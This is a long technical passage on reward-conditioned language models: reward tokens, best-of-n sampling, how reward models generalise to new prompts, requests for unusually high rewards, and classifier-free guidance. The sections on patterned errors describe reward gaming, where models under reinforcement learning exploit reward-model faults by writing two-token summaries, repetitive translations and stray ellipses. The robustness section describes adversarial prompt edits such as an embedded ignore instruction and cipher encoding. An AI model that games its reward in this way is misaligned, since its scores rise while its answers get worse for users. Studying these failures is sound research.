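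The best defence of Quark's pooled sort is that people usually want the same standard for toxicity on every prompt. A pooled label corresponds to a minimum score, and an ideal model meets that minimum on any prompt where some answer can. In the overlapping example, every answer scores at least 0.5 with the pooled top token, but a quarter of the answers to hard prompts score less with the per-prompt token. The Perspective API also scores all texts on a common scale, so Quark's toxicity experiment didn't depend on a constant that preference training had left undetermined.

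An experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski with another fixed standard supports the same conclusion. They used 541 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, with six answers to each. When they subtracted each prompt's average score, the share of selected answers that followed every instruction fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. As before, part of this drop would come from selecting answers to harder prompts.

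If developers want a fixed standard, though, a fixed threshold expresses it better than a pooled quantile. Korbak and colleagues labelled sentences with a fixed threshold in their pretraining experiments. A threshold of 0.5 stays at 0.5 when the mix of prompts changes, whereas the midpoint of the pool in the overlapping example would fall to 0.42 if 90% of the training prompts were hard. But a threshold doesn't guarantee examples of the label on every kind of prompt. Where hardly any answers reach it, the model has to extrapolate the label's meaning from other prompts, and sorting the same answers in a pool would leave the same gap.

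For helpfulness or correctness, the best standard is less obvious. A user with a hard question may prefer the best answer the model can give, even if it would rank as mediocre among answers to easy questions. A per-prompt token can be used to request that answer, but it doesn't indicate whether the answer is good enough to rely on, which an absolute score is meant to show.

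## Does the reward still measure quality on new prompts?

A reward token depends on two models generalising in turn. First, the reward model generalises from people's judgements to the answers that developers want to label. Then the reward-conditioned language model generalises from those labelled answers to users' prompts. Even if the language model generalises perfectly, a high-reward token can only elicit the kind of answer that the reward model scored highly.

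Suppose a reward model overrates answers with bullet points. Answers with the top label then contain bullet points more often than good answers do, so the token comes to mean partly "write a list". A user who asks for a letter of condolence may get one in bullet points, even though the reward model never scored that letter. If developers correct the reward model later, the token keeps its old meaning until they relabel the answers and retrain the language model.

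Best-of-n sampling instead uses the reward model at deployment, to choose among *n* answers to the user's prompt. This requires generating *n* answers per request, but developers can replace a faulty reward model immediately. When the reward model is accurate on the new prompt, it rejects bad answers that a reward token would not prevent. An inaccurate reward model introduces new errors, and choosing the highest-scoring answer favors answers that it overrates.

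Suppose one answer in 1,000 to a new kind of prompt has a flaw that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-64 then returns a flawed answer to about 6% of these prompts (1 − 0.999⁶⁴). If one answer in 100 has the flaw, it does so for 47%. An ideal token that covers the top fifth of answers to the prompt makes any answer at most five times as likely, so it returns flawed answers at most 0.5% and 5% of the time. If the flaw never appeared among the labelled answers, a trained network has seen no examples that would teach it to favour the flaw.

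### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

In 2023, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* tested one reward model on summaries, where the prompt is the text to summarise. With prompts and summaries in English, the model picked the preferred summary from a pair 72.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average accuracy was 70.3% with only the prompts translated into French, Spanish or German, 65.7% with only the summaries translated, and 64.4% with both translated.

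The drop in accuracy on new prompts is small, possibly in part because the reward model makes little use of the prompt. When the researchers replaced words at random, even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. A reward model that makes little use of the text being summarized can't reliably tell whether a summary is faithful to it.

The same study tested whether unfamiliar text could be detected from the scores. Given one familiar example and one with a translated prompt, the detector would pick out the translated one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector is too inaccurate for developers to rely on when deciding which labels to discard.

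Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model adds a final layer to a language model, which turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a score. An implicit one takes its score from the probabilities the language model gives the answer:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

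Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a constant. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on 2,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat. They built both kinds from the same six language models, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Test set | What changed | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out | Nothing | 75.2% | 64.6% |
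| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Wording of answers | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | Language of answers | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | Language of answers | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench maths | Prompts and answers | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | Prompts and answers | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | Prompts and answers | 75.4% | 83.0% |

On new subjects, the explicit models' accuracy ranged from near chance to as high as on familiar chat, so no single adjustment for new prompts would fit. When Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on 1,000 pairs of maths answers instead, accuracy was 97.1% on held-out maths and 48.7% on chat. These results are better evidence that accuracy can fall to about chance than of how often it does, because developers often train reward models on far more data.

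The gap in the paraphrase row has a fairly simple cause. If the language model's internal representations stay fixed, one training step on a preferred answer and a rejected one changes the explicit score of a new answer in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\,h_{\text{preferred}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\rangle$$

where each *h* is the representation of a prompt and answer together. The score rises if the new answer's representation is more closely aligned with the preferred one. These representations tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase should benefit too. The corresponding formula for an implicit model also depends on which exact tokens the answers share, and training can lower the score of an answer that says the same thing in different words. In a small experiment with answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement, the implicit models ranked about 2% of paraphrased pairs correctly,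 while the explicit models ranked all of them correctly.

This may also matter for the second generalisation. Conditioning on a label changes each answer's probability according to its chance of earning that label, and the logarithm of the change has the same form as an implicit reward. A reward-conditioned model therefore implicitly scores how likely each answer is to earn the label. These scores might depend too heavily on wording even if an explicit reward model supplied the labels. However, Razin and colleagues didn't test reward tokens, and they trained their models to rank pairs rather than to predict text.

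### Tests with reworded and new prompts

*RewardBench* (2024) is a widely used set of prompts about chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered these examples in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes were typos and paraphrases, and others were deliberately confusing. All ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate, sometimes doing worse than random guessing.

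A reward model can use formatting as a shortcut when judging maths answers. In RewardBench's maths examples, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which repeats the tests on reward models built from Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, also describes a tendency to rely on superficial formatting.

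Wu and colleagues then trained two reward models on HelpSteer2, one in the standard way and one with an extra penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently.

| Type of example | Standard: original | Standard: altered | With penalty: original | With penalty: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
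| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty improved results on altered text, except in the safety examples, but made them somewhat worse on the original text. These averages don't isolate prompt shift, because most of the changes affect the answers too. A few affect only the prompt. One inserts the chosen answer into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, and another encodes the prompt in a simple cipher.

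Even when the ranking was preserved, the scores often changed drastically. A change that affects every answer to a prompt equally doesn't alter which answer best-of-n picks, but it can alter labels based on a ranking pooled across prompts, just as the free constant in preference training can.

Wu and colleagues also used their reward models in two ways that resemble best-of-n and reward tokens. In the first, the reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each test prompt. In the second, they fine-tuned the language model on the best of 64 answers to training prompts, then took a single answer to each test prompt. Another language model judged the results. Among answers of similar length, those obtained with the more robust reward model won 58% and 57% of the time on two sets of prompts with best-of-64, but 52% after fine-tuning. The smaller advantage after fine-tuning could mean that a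 reward model's weaknesses matter less when it isn't run on the new prompt. But each figure rests on only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the difference may be chance. The fine-tuned model also had no reward token.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which were unreleased questions from real users. In most of the test, the reward model had to find the one right answer among four. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

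The new prompts don't account for all of this. A reward model that scores the right answer above a single wrong one 95% of the time would score it above three wrong ones about 86% of the time if its errors were independent (0.95³). The format alone could therefore lower the score by about 9 points, or less if the errors cluster on the same prompts. Malik and colleagues also chose harder tasks. The best reward model in their main comparison averaged 84.1%, but it scored the right answer highest only 66.3% of the time when the prompt contained a precise instruction such as "Answer without the letter u".

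*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 100 cases from each of five of the benchmark's categories to develop written guidance for language-model judges, then tested the judges on the remaining cases. This measures performance on new examples from familiar categories, so it provides little evidence about new kinds of prompts.

A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between scores on their benchmark and best-of-n results. But in reinforcement learning, performance could drop significantly if the reward model and the language model came from different model families. Developers who label answers with a reward model should probably test it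 on answers from the model they intend to train.

### How much of a high score is real

Choosing answers by score also selects for errors in the score. Let *Q* be how much better an answer is than the average answer to its prompt, and let the score be *Q* plus an error *N*. If the two are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected quality of an answer with score *s* is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid Q+N=s]=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_N^2}\;s$$

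where the two σ² are the variances of quality and error. If they are equal, half of the gain in score is real, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. If the variance of the error triples on new prompts, only a quarter of the gain is real, and the same answer is half a point better.

The scores can look better while the answers get worse. The top fifth of a normal distribution averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, which gives these results:

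| | Familiar prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of quality | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of error | 1 | 3 |
| Average gain in score, top fifth | 1.98 | 2.80 |
| Average gain in quality, top fifth | 0.99 | 0.70 |

With best-of-n, the reward model's larger error affects answers as soon as users send the new prompts. With a reward token, it affects them if developers used the reward model to label answers to prompts it couldn't score accurately. If only the deployment prompts are unfamiliar, the labels were as good as those in the first column. The language model may still generalize badly from them to the new prompts, but the reward model's larger error doesn't affect the answer.

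A trained network also averages out most of the random errors in its labels, but not consistent errors such as overrating long answers. If the network learned everything about quality and nothing about the random errors, its answers to familiar prompts would be 0.99 better than average and would score about 0.99 above average instead of 1.98. The lower score would not mean that the answers were worse than the labelled ones.

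Under the same assumptions, we can use the accuracy figures above to calculate how much of a gain in score is a real gain in quality. If *a* is the chance that the reward model correctly ranks two random answers to a prompt, that share is cos²(πa).

| Accuracy on pairs | Share of the gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 67% | 25% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% |

Razin and colleagues' explicit models averaged 75.2% on familiar answers and 66.5% on paraphrased and translated ones, almost the same drop as in the example. The match is only a rough guide to the size of the problem, because test pairs aren't random draws from a model's answers and some of the preferences counted as correct are wrong.

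The normal distribution also leaves out rare, enormous errors like the flaw in the best-of-64 example. With such errors, choosing more strictly can raise the score while lowering the quality. The error may also depend on quality, for instance if a reward model inflates scores most for answers that are confident and wrong.

### Errors that follow a pattern

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies three causes of reward-model errors that a language model can learn to exploit: annotator mistakes, accidental correlations in the training data, and covariate shift. Covariate shift here means that the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data.

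They demonstrated each with Sudoku. A model was given the start of a valid grid and had to complete it. A program could check whether the result was truly valid. The reward came from a classifier trained on data with a deliberate fault, and reinforcement learning then trained the model to increase that reward.

| Cause | Fault in the classifier's training data | Classifier's test accuracy | Grids written during reinforcement learning |
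|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation mistakes | 0.05% of examples were invalid grids marked valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | Under 15% valid |
| Accidental correlation | Nearly all invalid grids repeated a number among the last nine | 99.9% | 93% of those without such a repeat were invalid |
| Covariate shift | Every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | Under 10% valid |

The covariate-shift case is the most relevant to new prompts. The classifier wrongly accepted one in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 in 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. The higher error rate did not show up in its test accuracy because the test grids also ended in 1.

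The same thing happened with real text. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser with a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to its source articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. After reinforcement learning, over 90% of the summariser's outputs had two tokens or fewer, a length the classifier had never learned to judge.

In a translation experiment, the reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality whose training data contained very few repetitive translations. For long source texts, translations in which more than 40% of three-word sequences were repeats scored 42.7 on average, while those with few repeats scored 42.3. As training went on, the long translations became more repetitive while their BLEURT scores rose. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model didn't remove the problem.

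A learned reward can also reflect accidental correlations in human ratings. In another set of translations, human experts marked 98.3% of the ellipses as free of errors. A model trained on a reward learned from those marks put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations.

In all these experiments, reinforcement learning pushed the model towards whatever scored highest. Reward tokens should amplify errors in the reward less. In the first Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues also trained a model by next-token prediction on the grids marked valid, including the 500 mistakes. It completed 74.7% of grids correctly, whereas with reinforcement learning about 85% of the grids ended in 7. Next-token prediction on these grids is close to training with a "valid" label, because the model imitates the mistakes only about as often as they occur, which is once in 1,000 examples. Pang and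 colleagues suggest learning from fixed examples as one way to reduce the exploitation of reward errors.

That comparison used the annotators' labels. Labels from the classifier would have been less reliable, since it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers gave it. Repeated rounds, as in Quark, also weaken the protection, because an error that always gets the top label can become more common with each round.

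New prompts can create the same gaps without reinforcement learning. If developers train a reward model on long explanations and then use it to label answers to yes-or-no questions, it must score short answers that it never learned to judge. To remedy such gaps, Pang and colleagues consider it effective to keep collecting human judgements of the model's latest outputs. For reward tokens, developers would also need judgements of answers to the new kinds of prompts, and would then have to relabel the data and retrain.

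### Biased toxicity scores

A toxicity classifier can lose validity even when every automatic test looks good. Pang and colleagues point out that some annotators may give lower ratings to certain varieties of a language, even though the variety has no bearing on quality. A classifier trained on such ratings can score a polite sentence in a dialect as more toxic than the same sentence in the standard variety.

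Suppose all of a model's answers are equally polite, but 80% of those in the standard variety of a language get the "not toxic" label and only 40% of those in a dialect do. On general prompts, conditioning on the label reduces the share of answers in the dialect from the base model's 10% to about 5%. On prompts written in the dialect, it reduces the share from 80% to 67%. The token makes the model less likely to answer people in their own dialect without making any answer more polite.

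The toxicity scores would still improve on both kinds of prompt, so the model would pass a test of order or level that used the same classifier. Human ratings, such as those in Quark's tests, can also fail to reveal this bias if the test prompts contain little dialect or the raters share the annotators' preferences. A better test would compare texts with the same meaning in both varieties, as judged by people who speak the dialect.

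### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model by counting the words in an answer, comparing a result with a known solution or running code against tests. An unfamiliar subject doesn't make the program less accurate. In the noise example, the error variance is zero for whatever the program checks, so the whole gain in that respect is real.

RewardBench 2 used programs to check whether each answer followed precise instructions. Many leading reward models agreed with the programs' labels on only about 40% to 50% of these prompts, where random guessing would agree on 25%. If developers want a token that means "followed the instruction", they should use a program like these to assign it.

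An answer can pass a check and still be bad. For example, it can avoid the letter *u* as instructed but be useless, so Malik and colleagues also verified by hand that following the instruction hadn't spoiled the chosen answers. They checked every maths example by hand too, because programs that extract a final answer from a solution are brittle. Code can pass a weak set of tests and fail on other inputs.

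Programs that check answers need tests or known solutions. Developers can write or collect these for the training prompts, but users often ask for things that have neither. Correct labels remove the reward model's errors, but a reward token learned from exercises with known answers still has to work on questions without them. If a check is available at deployment, the developer can run it on the finished answer and reject a failure, whether or not the prompt contained a reward token.

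## Can the model deliver the reward level it is asked for?

Even when the training labels are correct, a user can request a higher score than the model has learned to produce. Suppose the training answers have scores from 1 to 10, and one in 200 answers to programming questions scored 10. The model has then trained on a few examples of what a request for 10 on a new programming question calls for. If no limerick scored above 7, a request for a 10-point limerick combines a label and a kind of prompt that never occurred together in training. A request for 12 is outside the range of training scores for every kind of prompt.

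More samples would help with the programming question, since Bayes' rule gives a definite result that the network can learn. They might help with the limerick, which is the kind of case prompt shift mostly produces, but we can't tell from the data whether a 10-point limerick is rare or beyond the base model's ability. They can't help with a request for 12, because no answer can earn that score. Users can't ask for an impossible score in Quark, which has no token above r₅, but they can when the label is a number or a phrase.

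### Asking for a score of 10

In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the most optimistic claim about such requests, that a model can learn from answers of every quality and extrapolate to better ones. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, however good or bad the two are.

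Their example is a prompt with one answer that scored 9 and another that scored 8. Ordinary DPO teaches the model to avoid the second answer, although it is nearly as good. Zhang and colleagues instead turn the pair into two training examples, each with a requested score *g* in the prompt, and prefer the answer whose score *r* is closer to the request:

$$R(x,y,g)=-(g-r(x,y))^2$$

| Requested score | R for the answer that scored 9 | R for the answer that scored 8 | Preferred answer |
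|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | −1 | The 9 |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | The 8 |
| 10 (not in training for this prompt) | −1 | −4 | The 9 |

After training, they always request 10. They expect the model to extend the pattern from 8 and 9 to 10, so this request is like the one for a limerick. Answers with the highest score are rare in the training data, but they do occur, so the request doesn't go beyond that data.

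The model may not need to learn what a 10-point answer looks like. An answer with the top score of 10 can't be the worse of its pair, so every training example that requests 10 favours the better answer. Requests for 8 favour the better answer in some pairs and the worse one in others. A request for 10 could therefore come to mean "prefer the better answer", which would carry over to prompts where no answer scored 10. The labels would keep their order, but a request for 10 would no longer mean an answer that scores 10.

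Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the shortfall at the top score. Let J be the average of R when the request is for the top score, π* the best policy, $\hat\pi$ the trained one, π_ref the starting model and N the number of relabelled pairs. Then, with high probability,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big[c\,(C^2+1)+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

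C measures how poorly the training data covers deployment prompts with the top score. It is the largest factor by which a candidate reward function's error on those prompts can exceed its typical error on the training pairs. C is large when the training data has few top-scoring answers to similar prompts, because a reward function can then fit the data well and still be badly wrong in deployment. If C rises from 10 to 20, the first term roughly quadruples, and developers need about 16 times as many pairs to bring it back down.

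The theorem lets deployment prompts differ from training prompts, but it assumes that C is finite, which may not be true for the limerick. The best policy is also limited to answers that the starting model could write. The constant *c* grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The proof covers a version of the method with an extra training term, while the experiments used ordinary DPO on the relabelled data. The theorem therefore shows how the error shrinks with more data, but it doesn't give developers a limit on the error that they could rely on.

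### What the gains come from

For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues relabelled UltraFeedback with the scores that GPT-4 had given its answers. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges each answer against a rival's. These are the win rates after an adjustment for length:

| Starting model (7 to 9 billion parameters) | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with requested scores |
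|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.7% | 18.8% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.9% | 21.5% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.2% | 50.7% | 59.3% |
| SPPO (a further-trained Gemma) | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.0% |

The method beats ordinary DPO by 2.5 to 9.7 percentage points. The average score on six academic benchmarks rose for four models and fell for Mistral, each time by less than one point. The method evidently improved answers to open-ended requests much more than it improved knowledge or reasoning.

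One experiment varied the requested score on the same AlpacaEval prompts, using Qwen2:

| Training | Requested score | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With requested scores | 10 | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| With requested scores | 8 | 28.7% | 25.6% |
| With requested scores | 6 | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | 10 | 24.4% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary DPO | None | 21.5% | 19.4% |

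This experiment is some of the best evidence that reward labels keep their order outside the training set, because it compares several labels on the same new prompts. But the prompts are general instructions, like UltraFeedback's, so the shift is mild. The experiment also doesn't test whether the answers reach the requested reward level, since a win rate doesn't show whether they would have scored 10, 8 and 6 on GPT-4's original scale.

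By the table's adjusted figures, the relabelled model beat ordinary DPO by 4.1 points even when asked for a reward of only 6, and asking for 10 added another 5.6 points. By the raw figures, the model did slightly worse than ordinary DPO when asked for 6, so nearly all of the gain depended on asking for 10.

Other experiments suggest that the method makes better use of the data. Relabelling doubles the number of training pairs, so Zhang and colleagues also relabelled only half of UltraFeedback to match the original number of pairs. Qwen2 still reached 29.6%, and Gemma 53.1%. The SPPO model had already been trained on UltraFeedback. Another round of ordinary DPO on the same data made it worse, but a round on the relabelled version made it better.

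Ordinary DPO also made rejected answers that had scored 5 or more much less likely, which relabelling largely prevented. When Zhang and colleagues removed the examples whose prompts set a rejected answer's high score as the target, Qwen2's win rate fell from 31.2% to 29.4%. Removing those with a rejected answer's low score as the target raised it slightly, to 31.8%. Part of the gain therefore comes from good answers that ordinary DPO discards, while examples of bad answers seem to add little.

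One test replaced GPT-4's scores with implicit rewards from a model trained on the same pairs by ordinary DPO. These labels contained no new judgements of quality, yet the win rate rose to 32.6%. The gain over ordinary DPO must therefore have come from the way training used the pairs, not from extra information in GPT-4's scores.

None of this rules out extrapolation. To test for it, researchers would need kinds of prompts for which no training answer scored 10. They would then have the same judge score the model's new answers and compare them with the best training answers. The published results don't separate prompts in this way.

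### Requests beyond the data

In control tasks, researchers have tested what happens when they request more reward than any example in the training data earned. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared two models on a simulated walking robot: the Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler network whose only inputs are the current state and the average reward per step still to be earned.

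With good training data, both RvS and the Decision Transformer coped with requests above the highest recorded return. When most recorded attempts were poor, RvS followed requests up to about the best return in the data, but asking for more than that produced a far lower return than asking for the maximum. The Decision Transformer's performance levelled off instead.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer could ignore an unfamiliar reward request, because the request enters the network as a separate token. To test this, they merged the request and the state into a single token. Performance then followed the request closely and dropped quickly once the request went beyond the data.

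A language model's reward token is usually separate from the prompt's tokens, so the model may behave more like the original Decision Transformer. Asking for too high a reward would then be fairly safe but useless. If requests for 8, 9 and 10 all give the same average reward on limericks, the model may have reached the highest reward it can get, or it may be ignoring reward tokens it never saw with limericks.

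Nguyen and colleagues propose a two-part remedy, ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC). The first part samples attempts with high returns more often during training, which didn't prevent the drop on its own. The second part takes attempts in the top 5%, adds a random amount to their return labels so that the labels exceed any return in the data, and trains the network to take the recorded actions anyway. The network thus learns to respond to an impossibly high request with the best behaviour it has seen.

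On nine datasets of simulated movement, CWBC raised RvS's average score from 64.6 to 76.5, where 100 is roughly an expert's performance. The request was always set to an expert's return. In the worst case, a running robot trained on mostly poor attempts, the score rose from −0.4 to 40.4. The Decision Transformer had less room to improve, and its average rose from 66.7 to 71.9.

Developers could adapt this to language models by also training on the best limerick, which scored 7, with its label changed to 8, 9 and 10. The model would then write its best limerick when asked for any of those scores. Asking for a higher score would no longer risk a worse limerick, but "10" would not mean a score of 10 on every prompt. The method also helps only with kinds of prompts that appear in training.

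An agent trained with CWBC can earn more than the best return in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues requested five times that return in the video games Qbert and Seaquest, where the recorded play was poor, and the agent earned much more than the recorded best. These games award points throughout, so an agent can beat the record by playing well for longer. A language model has less room to do this when its answer receives a single score.

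### The cost of a high target

Theory for diffusion models describes how the gap between requested and delivered reward grows as the request rises. These models, best known for generating images, start from random noise and remove it step by step. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies a procedure much like reward-token training. A reward model learns from a small labelled dataset and labels a large unlabelled one. The diffusion model trains on the newly labelled data, and the user then requests a reward of *a*.

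They proved that the gap between the requested reward and the average true reward is at most the sum of three errors. The first comes from the reward model, and it can grow with the target. The second comes from fitting the conditional distribution among realistic outputs, and the third from outputs that no longer resemble real data. In a simplified case, the second error is proportional to

$$\frac{a\,\max(a,d)}{n^{1/6}}$$

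where *n* is the number of unlabelled examples and *d* is the number of independent ways in which the data varies. Below *d*, doubling the target doubles this error. Above *d*, it quadruples it. Halving the error with more data alone would take 64 times as many examples.

Ordinary requests could fail at targets well below *d*, so the change at *d* is not a practical threshold. Rewards in this model have a standard deviation of at most 1, so if *d* is 16, a target of 16 is far beyond anything in the data. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) similarly finds, without a reward model, that the shortfall depends on how much the distribution for the requested reward differs from the training data.

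In a simulation by Yuan and colleagues, the average reward rose almost in proportion to the target at first, then began to fall as the target increased further. The rewards also became more spread out, mostly below the target.

They then tried targets from 1 to 16 on the image generator Stable Diffusion, with the prompt "A nice photo". The true reward came from a fixed network that happened to favour colourful natural scenes, and a second network learned to predict that reward from noisy examples. Raising the target raised the predicted reward, but also widened the gap between the predicted and true rewards. At high targets, the pictures became more vivid but their quality got worse, which the predicted reward did not show.

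This image test used the reward network during generation, whereas generation with reward tokens does not. The theory assumes a much simpler structure than text has, and it doesn't cover prompts. For language models, it supports a general warning that the further a request lies from the training data, the more the result depends on errors that can't be detected from the requested label. It doesn't support any particular number for this effect.

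### Amplifying the label's effect

If a reward token has too little effect, the user can strengthen it without choosing a higher label. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in image generation, compares the model's predictions with and without the label and exaggerates the difference. For a language model, the adjusted probability of the next token *v* satisfies

$$\log p_w(v)=\log p(v\mid x,y_{<t})+w\,\big[\log p(v\mid x,y_{<t},k)-\log p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big]+\text{constant}$$

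The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. A weight *w* of 0 gives the model's prediction without the label, 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and anything above 1 amplifies the label's effect. The model has to run twice for every token, and some training examples must have no label so that it learns to predict both with and without one.

For a choice between whole answers, Bayes' rule turns this into

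$$p_w(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)\;p(k\mid x,y)^w$$

Brun and Sun derived the same formula for repeated rounds of conditioning, so a single step with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three rounds of training.

If the success label matches the goal, a higher weight never lowers the average success rate *s*, because

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w[s]=\mathrm{Cov}_w(s,\log s)\ge 0$$

*Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (Peysakhovich and Berman, 2026) describes a general version of this result by Frans and colleagues (2025). Their method, CFGRL, trains a policy with a label for whether an action is optimal, then applies guidance. The guided policy is exactly the solution of a policy-improvement step, which raises expected reward while staying close to the old policy. CFGRL needs no separate network to estimate rewards.

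These results assume that the label shifts the probabilities in the right direction. Suppose that on a new kind of medical question, the model without a label gives a careful answer 70% of the time and a confident but wrong one 30% of the time. The top label should reduce the wrong answers to 20%. But if confident answers scored well on the training prompts, the label might instead raise them to 40%.

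| Weight | Wrong answers if the label's effect is right | Wrong answers if it is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 13% | 51% |
| 4 | 5% | 72% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 94% |

Compared with using no label, the mistake makes the result 10 percentage points worse at a weight of 1 and more than 40 points worse at a weight of 4. If the label has no effect on the new prompt, guidance does not change the probabilities at any weight, because there is no difference to amplify.

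A high weight can also make small errors about rare words large. Suppose an unsuitable word has a probability of 0.0001 without the label and, because of a fitting error, 0.0004 with it. A weight of 4 raises its probability to about 2.5%, and a weight of 8 raises it to about 87%. The limit on hidden harm also weakens as the weight rises, as it does over repeated rounds of conditioning.

With a perfect model and a fixed scorer, raising the guidance weight above 1 would have no effect if guidance were applied to whole answers, because each answer either always earns the label or never does. It would still have an effect if guidance were applied to individual tokens, because an unfinished answer may or may not go on to earn the label.

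Peysakhovich and Berman extended guidance to models that write one token at a time and to rewards with more than two values. Instead of requesting one target, their method samples a set *Y* of descriptions from real data and combines their effects:

$$\log p(v)+\frac{\gamma}{|Y|}\sum_{z\in Y}A(z)\,\big[\log p(v\mid z)-\log p(v)\big]$$

The notation omits the text so far, γ is the weight, and A(z) is the reward for description *z*, measured in standard deviations from the average of the set. The method steers the model towards descriptions with above-average rewards and away from those with below-average rewards. The sum approximates the effect of each possible next token on the expected final reward. Because the ratios are unstable for rare tokens, the method allows only tokens within the most likely 95% of the unguided distribution. This limit would exclude the unsuitable word above, but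 not the wrong medical answer.

The experiments used a 600-million-parameter Qwen model that writes molecules as strings of characters, with 24 reward functions that combined properties such as weight and solubility. The method improved rewards by about as much as a fairly long run of reinforcement learning, while the molecules stayed just as varied. Raising γ from 1 to 2 helped somewhat, and raising it further, up to 8, made no difference. That stability is reassuring for familiar requests, but the experiments didn't include unfamiliar prompts, where the label might have had the wrong effect.

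### Choosing a target

The molecule experiments also show that a single best target can be a poor choice when it is rare in the training data. Asking directly for the ideal combination of properties worked better than guidance on average, but it did worse than guidance or reinforcement learning for 4 of the 24 reward functions. Each of these functions rewarded a high value for one property and a low value for another, although the two usually rise together. The ideal combination therefore put familiar parts together in an unfamiliar way, as the 10-point limerick did.

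A fixed target based on the whole dataset doesn't solve this. Nguyen and colleagues compared requests for 80% of the highest recorded return, the full recorded maximum, an expert's return and twice an expert's return. For RvS, 80% of the maximum worked best on one of the three walking datasets and the full maximum worked best on the other two. With CWBC, requesting an expert's return matched or beat RvS's best result on all three, without tuning the target. For a language model, the maximum over all prompts would still be 10, which wouldn't help in choosing a target for limericks.

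Developers could instead choose a target for each prompt. They could train a predictor to estimate how often answers to that prompt earn each label, then request the highest label above some minimum frequency. Suppose it predicts that 0.1% of answers to a tax question would score 10, 6% would score 8 and 40% would score 6. With a minimum of 5%, the system would request 8. Ideal conditioning could then make a harmful answer at most about 17 times as likely, compared with 1,000 times for a request for 10. But the predictor also has to generalise, and if it overestimates how well the model handles an unfamiliar kind of question, the system will request too high a label.

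Labeling answers by their quantile within each prompt builds the adjustment into training, because every prompt has some answers that earn the top label. Peysakhovich and Berman's method doesn't require choosing a target, but for every token the model has to run once without a description and once with each sampled description. The descriptions are sampled from the overall training data, so they may suit an unfamiliar prompt poorly.

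Developers who have a sample of deployment prompts can try several reward targets on each kind of prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did with 6, 8 and 10, and keep the one that gives the best results. They can choose the guidance weight the same way. People or a reliable program should judge the answers, because in the Stable Diffusion test, choosing by the learned reward would have led to higher targets even as the pictures got worse.

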